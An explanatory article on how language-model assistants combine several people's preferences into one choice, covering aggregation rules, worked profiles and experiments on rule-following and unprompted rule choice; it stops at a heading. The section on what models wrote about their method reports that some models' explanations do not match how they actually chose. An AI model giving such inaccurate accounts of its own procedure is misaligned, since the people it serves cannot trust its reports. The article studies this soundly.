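# Language-model assistants that choose for several people at once

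## What is an assistant deciding when it chooses for several people?

A language-model assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that takes requests and replies in ordinary language. Many can also search the web, compare prices and make bookings. Usually one person talks to the assistant, but their request often concerns several people, who may not want the same thing.

A woman might ask an assistant to book four days away for herself and three friends, one of whom wants a beach, another museums, and the third to spend no more than 400 euros. A couple might ask which washing machine to buy when he cares about noise and she cares about price. Two flatmates might ask for a joint weekend plan when one wants to hike and the other wants to sleep late. The assistant could record all these wishes correctly and still have nothing to recommend, because it also needs a way to get from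 several wishes to one choice. If it replies "Lisbon" to the woman, it has taken that step, even if nobody in the group saw it happen or would have taken it the same way.

Computer scientists worked on this step well before conversational language models existed. A *group recommender* is a system that turns the preferences of several people into one recommendation for all of them. *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2025) lists tourism, music and restaurants among its applications. *Towards LLM-Enhanced Group Recommender Systems*, a 2025 workshop paper by Lubos, Tran and colleagues, counts even the scheduling poll Doodle as a very basic example, since people mark the times that suit them and the majority decides. The paper also concedes that few people use anything more elaborate. Netflix had run early studies, but its service still made recommendations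 to individuals, and Spotify offered groups little beyond shared playlists. The paper attributes this partly to rigid software that proposes an answer when people want help reaching one, and partly to privacy concerns. For example, someone planning a walking holiday may not want to tell the whole party about a bad knee.

### The rules

The research usually starts from a *preference profile*, a table of every member's rating of every option in one decision. For eight people choosing among fifty restaurants, the table holds 400 ratings. Waterschoot and colleagues assume that the table is full, either because the members rated everything or because a separate recommender estimated their ratings. An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that takes a preference profile and returns one choice for the group.

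The *additive rule* (papers write ADD, for "additive utilitarian") chooses the option with the highest sum of ratings. Write $r_i(a)$ for the rating that member $i$ gives to option $a$, and $A$ for the set of options. For a group of $n$ people the choice is

$$a_{\text{ADD}} = \arg\max_{a \in A} \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i(a)$$

where "arg max" means the option for which the quantity that follows is largest. When everyone rates everything, the highest sum is also the highest average. With gaps in the table the two come apart: an option with a single 8 beats an option with two 6s on average and loses to it on the sum. The sum also counts every member once, which a group may not want if one of them is paying.

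*Least misery* (LMS) chooses the option whose lowest rating is highest:

$$a_{\text{LMS}} = \arg\max_{a \in A} \min_{i} r_i(a)$$

To apply the rule by hand, one finds how satisfied the least satisfied member would be with each option, then picks the option where that level is highest. How much the other members like an option makes no difference.

*Most pleasure* (MPL) instead chooses the option with the highest single rating, whoever gave it. *Approval voting* (APP) sets a threshold and chooses the option that most members rate above it. Under a *turn-taking rule*, which papers label "Fairness" or FAI, members take turns picking options, and their picks form the group's ranking. This procedure is less fair than the label implies, as a small example shows.

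### One profile, worked through

*Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) gives an example in which these rules produce different results. Two users rate five options, A to E, from 0 to 10.

| Option | First user | Second user | Sum | Lowest | Highest | Ratings above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
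| D | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The additive rule gives C, with 10 points against 8 for D. Least misery gives D, because neither user rates D below 4 and every other option gets 2 or less from at least one of them. Most pleasure gives C, because one user rates it 9. Approval voting with a threshold of 3 gives D, the only option both users rate above 3.

Most of the table turns out not to matter. D is at least as good as A, B and E for both users, and better than each of them for at least one, so the real contest is between C and D. Moving the pair from D to C takes three points from the first user and gives five to the second. Someone who favours C thinks that the five outweigh the three. Someone who favours D thinks that a person left at 1 has a complaint which the other person's pleasure does not answer. Both are respectable things to think about dinner with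 a friend, and the ten numbers do not tell against either. (When Du gave this profile to three language models and left the method to them, two answered C and one answered D.)

The results of the two remaining rules, approval voting and turn-taking, depend on further choices. With an approval threshold anywhere from 4 to 8, only the second user's 9 for C counts as approval, so C wins instead of D. With a threshold of 1, B, D and E tie. So even when a group agrees to use approval voting, whoever sets the threshold can determine the outcome. Turn-taking depends on who goes first. If the second user does, C ranks first. If the first user does, she has to break a tie between B and D, and if she picks B, the group's top choice is no better for her than D and worse for the second user.

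A *conflict profile* is a preference profile on which the additive rule and least misery choose different options. Lubos and colleagues give an example with three users and four films that is not a conflict profile. The third film, rated 5, 4 and 5, has both the best average and the best minimum, so both rules choose it. A group may need a rule only when such an easy choice is unavailable. If the third film were sold out, the first film (4, 5 and 2) and the second (3, 4 and 4) would tie for the next-best average, and least misery would break the tie in favour of the second, whose lowest rating is higher.

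Even when the additive rule and least misery agree, another rule may choose differently. In a sample profile from Waterschoot and colleagues, one user rates five items 4, 2, 2, 10 and 9, and the other rates them 10, 7, 3, 4 and 7. The additive rule and least misery both choose the fifth item, which has a sum of 16 and a lowest rating of 7. Most pleasure chooses the first or the fourth, each of which one user rates 10 and the other rates 4. Du notes that the additive rule and least misery are two established procedures among many, so their agreement does not prove that all reasonable procedures agree.

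### Does one person's 8 equal another's?

Every calculation so far has assumed that the two users' numbers measure the same thing. This is an assumption about people, and it can't be checked with arithmetic. Some people give an 8 to any meal that arrives hot, while others save it for the best meal of the year.

Suppose that the first user in Du's profile rates sparingly, so that her 4 expresses what most people would express by 8. Doubling her ratings gives 0, 8, 2, 8 and 4. The sums become 4, 10, 11, 12 and 6, so the additive rule now gives D instead of C, although neither user has changed her mind and each still ranks the five options in the same order. The same change occurs if her ratings are multiplied by any factor $k$ above five-thirds, because D's sum, $4k + 4$, is then greater than C's, $k + 9$.

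Least misery also depends on how people use the rating scale, but in a different way. Suppose the first user is instead a harsh marker, who gives every option four points less than her friend would for the same degree of liking. Adding the four points back turns her ratings into 4, 8, 5, 8 and 6. The lowest ratings for the five options are then 4, 2, 5, 4 and 2, so least misery switches from D to C. The additive choice does not change, because the correction raises every sum by four. The additive rule therefore requires one extra point to mean the same for both people, while least misery requires a given rating to mark the same degree of contentment. A group could meet one requirement without meeting the other.

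Turn-taking avoids the difficulty because it uses only each member's own order of preference. However, it cannot take into account how strongly members feel, so a member with a mild preference gets the same turn as one with a passionate preference.

Du assumes that ratings are comparable across users. In one set of profiles, which a computer generated at random, the 0–10 scale had the same stated interpretation for both users. A second set came from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, in which people had rated films from half a star to five for themselves, not for a joint decision. Du paired people who had rated the same films, used their ratings unchanged, and lists the assumption of comparability among the study's limitations. The assumption is fair in an experiment about rules, but it doesn't establish that the ratings of four friends planning a holiday are comparable.

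One repair is to scale up everyone's ratings until each person's favourite scores 10, but this also assumes that everyone's favourite matters equally. On Du's profile, it gives D about 14.4 and C 12.5, so the additive rule picks D. It also gives a friend who would be happy anywhere as much weight as one who has saved for this trip for two years. Whether that is right depends on facts about the friends that the ratings don't include.

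People can also misreport their ratings on purpose. If the first user knew that the assistant added up ratings, she could report a 10 for D instead of a 4, and D would win by 14 to 10. Lubos and colleagues mention such "hidden agendas" as one obstacle to group recommenders. Their examples are strategy meetings, recruitment and funding decisions, and they seem to consider choosing a restaurant or a meeting date less fraught. A shared holiday with a large bill is probably somewhere in between.

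### What a language model changes

A conventional group recommender takes ratings as numbers and combines them using a rule that a programmer wrote into the code. A language model can choose for a group without numerical ratings or a programmed rule.

People in a group chat do not rate fifty restaurants from 0 to 10. They write that they don't mind where they eat, or that they had Thai yesterday. Lubos and colleagues expect language models to turn such remarks into something that a recommender can use, and they illustrate it with three people choosing among four films, A to D. One is completely flexible. Another would really like C and refuses D. The third is in no mood for horror or action and will accept only B or C. The model could infer, correctly, that C suits everyone. The case is easy because the remarks include a refusal and a statement of indifference. A plain rating hides these,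 since a 2 may mean "I would rather not" or "I will stay at home". Such remarks can also provide some of the evidence about strength of feeling needed to address the comparability problem.

The conversion has drawbacks. The person who refused D wrote nothing about A or B. If C were unavailable, the model would have to guess how she felt about B, and that guess would count as much as a stated wish. Remarks in a shared chat also influence one another. Lubos and colleagues describe two such effects from psychology. In emotional contagion, one member's enthusiasm for a destination raises the others' opinion of it. In groupthink, members go along with a dominant person and keep their own views to themselves. Either effect may make the chat look like consensus when the members, asked separately, would have produced a conflict profile. Lubos and colleagues suggest that a model could spot the silent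 members and draw them in, but they report no test of this. The experiments by Du and by Waterschoot and colleagues do not test it either, since both gave the models explicit ratings.

A model can also change the list of options, which the rules above take as fixed. It might propose a fifth film that everybody likes better, or suggest a trip with both hiking and a city when two people want to hike and one prefers cities (both examples are from Lubos and colleagues). This is often the most useful thing a human organiser does. It works better when a plan can include several people's wishes, as a weekend can include a late morning and an afternoon walk. The couple buying a washing machine will only buy one, and if the quiet one costs twice as much as the cheap one, one of them won't get what they wanted.

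The assistant also decides which rule to use for combining the members' wishes. With a conventional system, anyone who can read the code can find out whether it adds ratings or protects the least satisfied member. A request such as "find somewhere we'll all like" doesn't specify a rule, and the reply may contain only a restaurant and an address. Du observes that a model which gives one definite answer to a conflict profile has thereby settled how the wishes combine, whether or not anybody raised the matter. Choosing a rule is separate from being able to apply it correctly. Lubos and colleagues go further and propose that the model vary the rule on purpose. If the chat history showed that one member's wishes had lost out for a long time, the model could switch to a strategy that favours that member. A considerate friend might do the same, but would usually tell the group.

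Finally, an assistant may carry out the choice as well as suggest it. In November 2026, the restaurant service Zest Maps launched a concierge that people can add to a group chat. Laguilles (2026) reports in *Zest launches AI restaurant concierge for group chats* that it weighs the participants' different tastes, returns options intended to suit the whole group, and can reserve the table in the same conversation. The concierge draws on up to two years of an existing user's dining history but has only a newcomer's texts to start with, so it may start with much more evidence about some members of a group than others. A suggestion leaves time for someone to object, but once the assistant has booked the table, anyone who objects has to ask the others to undo the booking.

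### Which assistants can join a group

In 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft moved to withdraw group chats from their general-purpose assistants. OpenAI had begun piloting group chats in ChatGPT in November 2025, for up to 20 people, and Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025) described trips and events among their uses. According to OpenAI's *Group chats in ChatGPT*, the company had taught the model to follow a conversation and judge when to reply and when to stay quiet. Since July 9, 2026, nobody can create or join a group chat, according to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*. Existing chats are read-only in the United Kingdom, and members elsewhere can keep writing as long as OpenAI keeps messaging enabled. Microsoft's Copilot had a similar feature for up to 32 people, which The Decoder's *Microsoft Copilot introduces a group chat feature* covered at its launch. Microsoft is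 withdrawing it account by account and will not carry over old conversations, according to its *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features*. In the workplace, Copilot can still take part in Teams group chats, where Microsoft says its answers draw on the data of the person who asks.

Meta AI is still the most widely available assistant in consumer chats. WhatsApp advertises it for coordinating a meet-up with friends, and EFF, a digital-rights organisation, explained in 2025 that people can call it up in any WhatsApp group by typing "@Meta AI". A privacy setting lets a chat turn off some AI features. Google has focused on planning. Its experiment Tabletop, which Nurik (2026) announced on November 11 in *Try Tabletop*, gives a group interactive itineraries, polls and brackets. People can vote, react and edit together in real time, as Sood (2026) describes in *Google's new Tabletop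 experiment wants to fix the worst part*, but so far only adults in the United States can join the waitlist. In the Gemini app, people with Google Workspace accounts can share snapshots of a chat, according to Google Workspace's *Share chats, canvases, and generated media from the Gemini app* (2026), but this falls short of a joint conversation. Start-ups, including Zest and Wabi, also offer assistants for groups. Wabi's shared assistant opened to the public on October 19 and can make a calendar inside the group's chat and help plan a trip, according to EconoTimes' *Replika Founder Opens Wabi's AI Assistant for Group Chats* (2026).

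OpenAI's newer personal agent, Dot, does the opposite. It can exchange texts only with its owner, according to Engadget's *OpenAI now lets you text your Dot agent* (2026). A person can still ask such an agent to plan for a family or a group of friends. The preference profile then holds that person's own wishes and their report of everyone else's, which the others have no chance to correct. Du's printed profile happens to have the same form, with one user's ratings in a row labeled "You" and the other's in a row labeled "Other".

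## Can a language model apply a rule it is given?

Suppose the four friends agree on least misery and tell the assistant so. A conventional group recommender would return the right option every time, because programs compare numbers reliably. A language model writes its answer as text, piece by piece, and can make mistakes along the way. In *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, Waterschoot and colleagues measured how often this happens.

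The researchers used a computer to generate 1,000 groups. Each group had two, four or eight members and 5, 10, 25 or 50 options, with a random rating from 0 to 10 for every pair of member and option, so a group had between 10 and 400 ratings. For each group, the researchers picked one of four rules at random (additive, least misery, most pleasure or approval voting) and gave the model the ratings and a description of the rule in words. A short program calculated the correct answer. Because the ratings were random and the options had no content, the experiment tests only whether a model can follow an instruction about numbers.

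Four openly available models, Mistral, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi-4, answered for every group. They have 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by 2026 standards. The researchers wanted models that run on an ordinary local machine, partly because people may not want to send their ratings to a company's server. Phi-4, the largest, answered correctly for 83% of the groups, Mistral for 73%, and Llama and Gemma for 56% each.

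Accuracy also varied by rule, averaging 82% across the four models for most pleasure, 69% for approval voting, 62% for the additive rule and 58% for least misery. The experiment didn't examine why accuracy varied.

### Ties and lenient marking

These percentages depend on how the researchers marked the answers. Several options can tie under a rule, and the models were instructed to list all the winners in that case. Waterschoot and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it shared at least one option with the correct list, so if items 1 and 3 tied, a model that returned only item 3 was marked correct. They reasoned that a group eats at one restaurant, so either winner would do.

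Some rules produce many more ties than others. Most pleasure and least misery each judge an option by a single rating, which can take only eleven values, so options often tie. Sums of eight people's ratings range from 0 to 80, so they tie less often. Waterschoot and colleagues name most pleasure and least misery as the rules most prone to long lists of ties in large groups.

A rough calculation shows how much this helps. If every whole number from 0 to 10 is equally likely, the chance that at least one of eight members gives a particular option a 10 is

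$$1 - \left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^8 \approx 0.53$$

With fifty options, about 27 therefore tie for first place under most pleasure, so a model that ignored the ratings and picked an option at random would be right more than half the time. With two members, about nine options tie. Under least misery, on the same assumption, fewer than two options tie on average in the largest groups, and a random guess would be right about 4% of the time. So most pleasure ranked first among the rules partly by luck, and least misery ranked last even though the marking slightly favoured it.

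Lenient marking also favors models that list too many options, since an answer naming all fifty could never be marked wrong. The correct lists had 2.87 options on average. Mistral averaged 3.80, which the researchers acknowledge may partly explain why it scored best of the four models at 100 and 200 ratings. Phi-4 averaged 2.36, so its lead in the overall results doesn't come from listing extra options. The researchers also acknowledge that requiring the complete list of winners would have lowered the scores.

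They also asked Mistral and Phi-4 for a ranked top ten and scored it with NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for good options near the top. Phi-4 fell from 0.97 at 100 ratings to 0.74 at 400, and Mistral from 0.78 to 0.67. Those lower scores are less reassuring than they look, because Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, found in a later experiment that a randomly ordered list scored about 0.5 for four members and fifty options. That experiment used ratings from 0 to 100 to reduce ties.

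### Why accuracy falls as the table grows

Phi-4 was nearly perfect for every size up to 80 ratings (eight people and ten options). All four models declined from 100 ratings onward. The effect of group size is clearest among the groups with fifty options, where only the number of members changes. Phi-4 was right for 74% of pairs, 53% of groups of four and 40% of groups of eight.

One explanation is that small errors add up. Applying the additive rule to two people and five options takes five additions and four comparisons, or nine steps. Eight people and fifty options require 350 additions and 49 comparisons, or 399 steps. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes how a small chance of error at each step becomes a large chance of failure over many steps. If each step independently goes wrong with probability $p$, the chance that all $n$ steps go right is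 $(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.003$, that chance is 97% for nine steps and 30% for 399.

A study of a different kind of arithmetic gives some support for this. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked much larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, to add two numbers of up to 100 digits. Accuracy dropped as the numbers got longer, and mistakes in carrying a digit looked largely like independent random errors with a fixed probability.

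The formula doesn't fit Phi-4 very well, though. Under the additive rule, eight people and ten options need 79 steps, while two people and fifty options need 99. The formula predicts accuracies of 79% and 74%, but Phi-4 was nearly perfect on the first task and reached only 74% on the second. Long lists of options seem to be difficult in themselves, even when each sum has only two numbers. The formula is also too strict in one respect, because a small error in the total for a restaurant that is far behind does not change which restaurant wins.

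The models also could not write down intermediate totals, because the prompt asked for only the name of the rule and the recommendation. Writing more does not necessarily make a model more accurate, however. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 53 models on fourteen basic tasks, including finding the sum, the lowest and the highest of up to 64 numbers. Phi-4 averaged 79%. Two versions of the same size that Microsoft had trained to reason at length averaged 72% and 70%, and wrote at least sixteen times as much text.

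### What changed when the prompt changed

Waterschoot and colleagues then tried several changes with Phi-4 on the 245 groups that had fifty options. Adding worked examples helped most, raising accuracy from 57% to 85%. Before the real question, the prompt showed three other groups, with two, four and eight members, and the correct recommendation for each under the same rule.

The examples contained 700 ratings in total, which made the prompt much longer, but the model still did better. Prompt length alone therefore can't explain the earlier failures. The examples showed only a table and the right answer, without any working. They may have clarified the verbal description of the rule, in which case some of the earlier failures were misunderstandings rather than arithmetic slips. They may also have shown the model that a long list of tied winners is acceptable, which the marking rewards. The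 researchers report the length of the lists only for the original prompt, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from longer lists.

Two other changes made little difference. Accuracy was 59% when the prompt also asked for a short explanation to the group, and 53% when film titles replaced labels such as "Item_7". The rise of two points is about five of the 245 groups and the fall of four points is about ten, so neither result is good evidence of an effect. Asking for an explanation would be unlikely to help if the model wrote it after the recommendation, because it had already chosen. Accuracy did not improve with film titles, which suggests that the clean, anonymous tables were not what made the task hard.

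The arrangement of the ratings mattered a lot. The original prompt listed the ratings option by option. The researchers also tried listing them member by member, and putting them in a plain table with one row per member and one column per option. Here are Phi-4's results for fifty options, with the worked examples for comparison.

| Members | Ratings | Listed by option | Listed by member | Table, one row per member | By option, with worked examples |
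|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 74% | 59% | 58% | 93% |
| 4 | 200 | 53% | 24% | 45% | 92% |
| 8 | 400 | 40% | 16% | 40% | 71% |

(The first column of results averages about 55%, slightly below the 57% that the researchers give for the original prompt.)

All four rules need several people's ratings of the same option. Listing ratings by option puts these numbers side by side, while listing them by member spreads them across the prompt. Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026), in *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, found a similar pattern with three small models that had to look up one value in a table of 256. When the table had 4 rows and 64 columns, writing it column by column, with each column's name beside its values, raised accuracy by 35 to 59 percentage points. When it had 64 rows and 4 columns, writing it row by row was better by 42 to 54 points.

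One model's mistakes were more often in the column than in the row. When it read the wide table row by row, it found the right row 69% of the time and the right column 4% of the time. In a table of restaurant ratings with a row for each friend, that would mean using the right friend's rating of the wrong restaurant. Looking up a value is simpler than applying a rule, and Ma and colleagues do not claim to have found the mechanism, so their result makes the explanation plausible but does not prove it.

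Wishes in a group chat arrive grouped by person, because each friend writes a message about several places. An assistant that passed those messages along unchanged would be using the arrangement on which Phi-4 did worst.

### Newer models on a smaller problem

Newer models appear to have overcome Phi-4's difficulty in applying a rule they are given. In the experiment that Du published in August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus gave the correct answer all 1,500 times when told to use either the additive rule or least misery, compared with 83% for Phi-4.

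But Du's profiles had two people and five options, or ten ratings, and Phi-4 was already close to perfect at that size. The two experiments differed in both models and difficulty, so the difference in scores can't be credited to either one alone. Du also left out the most-pleasure rule and approval voting, and picked only profiles with a single winner under each rule, so the models never faced ties.

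A model with a perfect score on small problems could also still fail on large ones. Each model gave 500 answers, and one that failed on 0.6% of such questions would have about one chance in twenty of answering all 500 correctly. If its errors accumulated as in the formula above, the same model would fail on almost a quarter of the additive problems with eight people and fifty options. This calculation is pessimistic, and the 2026 models may well handle 400 ratings without difficulty. Running them on the 1,000 invented groups would settle the question, and the code for generating those groups is public.

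Tests of other tasks give reasons for caution, though none is a close match. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) asked models to sort many short texts into categories and then answer questions about the totals. Most models scored below 50% once the input reached about 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Supplying the categories raised the scores of the four models tested this way by only 1 to 11 points, so most of the difficulty lay in finding and combining the entries. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) still describes the benchmark as one that leading models have not mastered. But a group's 400 ratings would take up a tiny fraction of such an input. Openly available models also vary widely. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026), a test of carrying out procedures step by step, accuracy ranged from 1.5% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to 60%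 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

### Leaving the arithmetic to code

An assistant that can run code doesn't need to add up the ratings in text at all. If `ratings` holds a list of numbers for each option, the additive rule takes one line of Python:

`max(ratings, key=lambda option: sum(ratings[option]))`

Replacing `sum` with `min` makes the line apply the least misery rule. It works as well for 400 ratings as for 10, but when options tie, it returns only the first. A more thorough program would list them all.

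Code execution helped greatly in the experiment by Bie and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually wrote a short program when it could run one, and it was the only system tested whose accuracy stayed close to 100% on long numbers. It still made some errors because it did not use the tool or copied the result incorrectly. Ma and colleagues likewise recommend database queries or similar software for exact retrieval from tables.

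A program calculates with whatever ratings it receives, and in a conversation the model has to supply them. In Du's two-person profile, C beats D under the additive rule by 10 points to 8 because the second user rates C at 9. If she had written "I'd really like C" instead, and the model had recorded this as a 6, D would have won by 8 points to 7, and the program would have run without an error.

The program also needs a rule, and correct arithmetic doesn't settle whether that should be `sum` or `min`. *Consensus vs. Dissent* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2026) describes a recommender that separates this choice from the arithmetic. Ordinary software calculates what six rules would recommend, and a language model estimates how fair, satisfying and agreeable each result would seem to people. Those estimates determine which rule is used for the group.

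## What does a language model do when nobody names the rule?

People who ask an assistant to choose for a group rarely name a rule, so the model has to decide how to combine the members' wishes. In *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, Waterschoot and colleagues examined how four small models do this. Du studied the same question in three newer commercial models in 2026, and also varied what the users told the model about who should choose the rule.

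### Ten picks from a table of random ratings

Waterschoot and colleagues generated 1,500 groups of four people and assigned each person's rating of every option at random, from 0 to 100. A third of the groups had 25 options, a third had 50 and a third had 75. The prompt told the model that it was an expert in making and explaining group recommendations, described the table of ratings, and asked for a list of ten options with an explanation. Llama 3.1, Mistral NeMo, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, which have 8 to 14 billion parameters, each answered for every group. The options had labels such as "Item_7" and no other description, so the models could use only the 100 to 300 ratings to choose.

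The researchers then worked out the top ten under each of four rules (additive, most pleasure, least misery and approval voting) and measured how closely each model's list resembled it. Their measure was NDCG@10, the score already met in the rule-following tests (the letters stand for normalized discounted cumulative gain, and the number for the ten places it covers). Each option has points that reflect how well it does under the rule. The formula discounts these points by the option's place in the list and divides the total by the best total that any list could reach:

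$$\text{NDCG@10} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\frac{g_j}{\log_2(j+1)}$$

Here $g_j$ stands for the points of the option in place $j$, and $Z$ is the sum that the ideal list would get.

The score can stay high even when a model gets the order wrong. Suppose three options are worth 3, 2 and 1 points. The right order gives 3 + 1.26 + 0.5 = 4.76. Swapping the first two gives 2 + 1.89 + 0.5 = 4.39, which is a score of 4.39 / 4.76 = 0.92. Reversing the whole order gives 3.76, a score of 0.79.

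For this reason the researchers also scored lists of ten options picked at random. The table gives the average scores, first for 25 options and then for 75.

| | Additive | Most pleasure | Least misery | Approval voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.92 / 0.77 | 0.88 / 0.69 | 0.82 / 0.67 | 0.86 / 0.69 |
| Mistral NeMo | 0.89 / 0.74 | 0.86 / 0.66 | 0.82 / 0.65 | 0.84 / 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.91 / 0.72 | 0.95 / 0.72 | 0.77 / 0.58 | 0.88 / 0.64 |
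| Phi-4 | 0.91 / 0.81 | 0.91 / 0.78 | 0.79 / 0.69 | 0.86 / 0.72 |
| Random list | 0.67 / 0.41 | 0.66 / 0.42 | 0.67 / 0.43 | 0.67 / 0.40 |

Llama, Mistral and Phi-4 came closest to the additive rule, and Gemma came closest to most pleasure. The margins were often small. Phi-4 matched both rules equally well with 25 options, as did Gemma with 75.

The random lists matched the rules less well as the number of options grew, since two lists of ten drawn from 25 options share four on average, while two drawn from 75 share one or two. (The effect depends on scoring only the top ten places. *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (Wang, 2013) proves that when the score covers the whole ranking, it approaches 1 for any ranking, good or bad, as the number of items grows.) A model's scores at 25 and 75 options therefore aren't directly comparable. Phi-4's match with the additive rule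 fell from 0.91 to 0.81, but as a share of the distance from the random score to a perfect 1, it fell only from 73% to 68%. Gemma's share fell from 73% to 53%, which is a real decline.

### Why a close match doesn't identify the rule

The four rules recommend many of the same options, because an option that everybody rates highly does well under all of them. In a rough calculation with 25 options and four random ratings per option, a ten-option list made purely by least misery shares about seven options with the additive list, and one made purely by most pleasure shares six or seven. A model could follow least misery exactly and still look fairly additive. Waterschoot and colleagues did not report how the rules score against one another, which would have shown how much of a score of 0.88 comes from overlap alone.

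By the same calculation, the models' agreement with the additive rule looks less like addition than the averages suggest. With 75 options, the ten highest sums should include six or seven of the ten best options under least misery but only three or four of the ten best under most pleasure, because one rating near zero rules out a very high sum, while many options have one high rating without a high sum. A model that simply added would therefore match least misery better than most pleasure. All four models matched most pleasure better at all three sizes. They seem to have given extra weight to options with a conspicuously high rating, which could be a kind of preference or just a side effect of scanning a long table for large numbers.

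In the earlier tests by Waterschoot and colleagues, Phi-4 often made mistakes on large tables even when the prompt named the rule. So even if Phi-4 had chosen the additive rule here, its lists would not have matched the additive list perfectly. A score of 0.81 could come from adding incorrectly or from following a different procedure correctly.

The comparison with approval voting is complicated by ties, because its top ten depends partly on how they are broken. Four people can give an option only zero to four approvals, so many of the 25 or more options must tie. The fine rating scale doesn't prevent this, because approval voting only counts how many ratings pass a threshold.

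They also checked whether the models behaved differently when the members agreed. They averaged the distance between each pair of members' ratings, and called a group "uniform" if its members were more than one standard deviation closer together than average and "divergent" if they were more than one further apart. This gave 242 uniform and 236 divergent groups. The match with each rule was usually slightly better for uniform groups, but in 36 of 48 comparisons the difference was no more than 0.05.

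This is weak evidence that agreement doesn't matter, because the groups hardly differed in how much their members agreed. Random ratings put nearly all groups at about the same distance, with a standard deviation of about 6% of the average distance for 25 options and less for 75. Even the "uniform" groups were four strangers with unrelated tastes. Four old friends would have much closer tastes, but the experiment included no groups like that.

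### What the models wrote about their method

The prompt also asked each model to explain its procedure, with an example, in a way that someone who knew nothing about recommender systems could understand. Waterschoot and colleagues labeled the explanations with a program that looked for key phrases, allowed for small variations in spelling, and could give an explanation several labels. The researchers also labeled 100 explanations by hand, and their labels agreed substantially with the program's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give).

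The table shows the percentage of explanations with each label, again with the result for 25 options first and the result for 75 second. "Undefined popularity" covers statements such as "I recommended the most popular items", which don't include how the model measured popularity.

| | Averaging | Undefined popularity | Similarity of users or items | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 21 / 74 | 76 / 23 | 26 / 75 | 15 / 6 |
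| Mistral NeMo | 67 / 78 | 25 / 22 | 1 / 1 | 11 / 64 |
| Gemma 3 | 74 / 79 | 24 / 18 | 5 / 1 | 27 / 26 |
| Phi-4 | 97 / 94 | 2 / 6 | 0 / 1 | 28 / 46 |

Averaging and adding give the same list on a full table, so Phi-4's explanations fit its lists fairly well. Gemma's fit less well. It described averaging in about three-quarters of its explanations at 25 options, where its lists came closest to most pleasure. The mismatch is suggestive, but the rules overlap too much to support a firmer conclusion. The published figures are also averages over 500 groups, so we can't tell from them whether the lists Gemma explained by averaging were the ones that departed from averaging.

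Llama's explanations made it seem more methodical as the table grew. With 25 options, its lists were the most additive of all, yet only 21% of its explanations mentioned averaging, and most referred to some unexplained popularity. With 75 options, 74% mentioned averaging, but its lists had moved further from the additive ones.

The references to diversity are the hardest to reconcile with the task. A diverse list of restaurants might have one Thai place and one pizzeria, but "Item_7" and "Item_31" have no cuisine, so the most a model could have done was pick options liked by different members. Similarity between users can at least be calculated from ratings, although any similarity in random ratings is accidental. The researchers suggest that the models really did combine several procedures, balancing averages against diversity or similarity, and that this partly explains why their lists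 moved away from the additive rule as the number of options increased. Alternatively, the models may have made more mistakes with longer tables and mentioned diversity because people usually do when writing about recommender systems. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The prompt's output format put the recommendation before the explanation, so the models probably wrote their ten options before describing their method.

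Language models' explanations are usually informative about their behavior, but some mislead. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested this by giving other models a model's explanation and having them predict what that model would do. About 7% of the explanations from leading models led every predictor to the wrong answer, compared with about 15% for two very small open models, with about a billion parameters or fewer. The tasks did not involve choosing for groups, and Waterschoot and colleagues' four models are in between in size, so neither figure applies to them directly. A group that wants to know which rule led to its restaurant choice would do better to recompute the result from the ratings than to ask the model.

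### Profiles on which two rules disagree

The overlap between rules is a problem only on profiles where they agree. Du, an independent researcher, therefore built most of the audit from conflict profiles, where the additive rule and least misery pick different options. A model that names one option on such a profile can match at most one of the two rules. Every profile had two people and five options.

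One set of 1,000 profiles used computer-generated ratings, and another set of 1,000 used the MovieLens film ratings described earlier. No film rater appeared in more than one pair. Each set contained 600 conflict profiles and two control groups of 200. In one control group, both people had the same favorite and both rules chose it. In the other, the two people had different favorites but both rules chose the same option.

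These proportions came from quotas, so they don't show how often two real people's wishes would produce a conflict profile. Choosing for two people may well be easier on most evenings.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus answered every profile under three prompts, which made 18,000 answers in all:

- In the *unspecified* condition, the user asked for a joint recommendation and wrote nothing about how to combine the preferences.
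- In the *retained* condition, the user wrote that the model should not decide how to trade the two people's preferences off against each other. If different reasonable approaches could lead to different choices, the model was to consult the user before making a final recommendation.
- In the *delegated* condition, the user let the model choose a reasonable way of combining the preferences, and asked for a recommendation with a brief explanation of the approach.

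An automated judge recorded whether each answer endorsed one specific option, and whether it described the results of different approaches. The judge's input left out which model had answered and which options the rules favored. People who checked 270 of the answers agreed with the judge on 98.5% to 100% of the labels behind the main results. A separate program compared the chosen options with the two rules' winners.

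### Answering and asking

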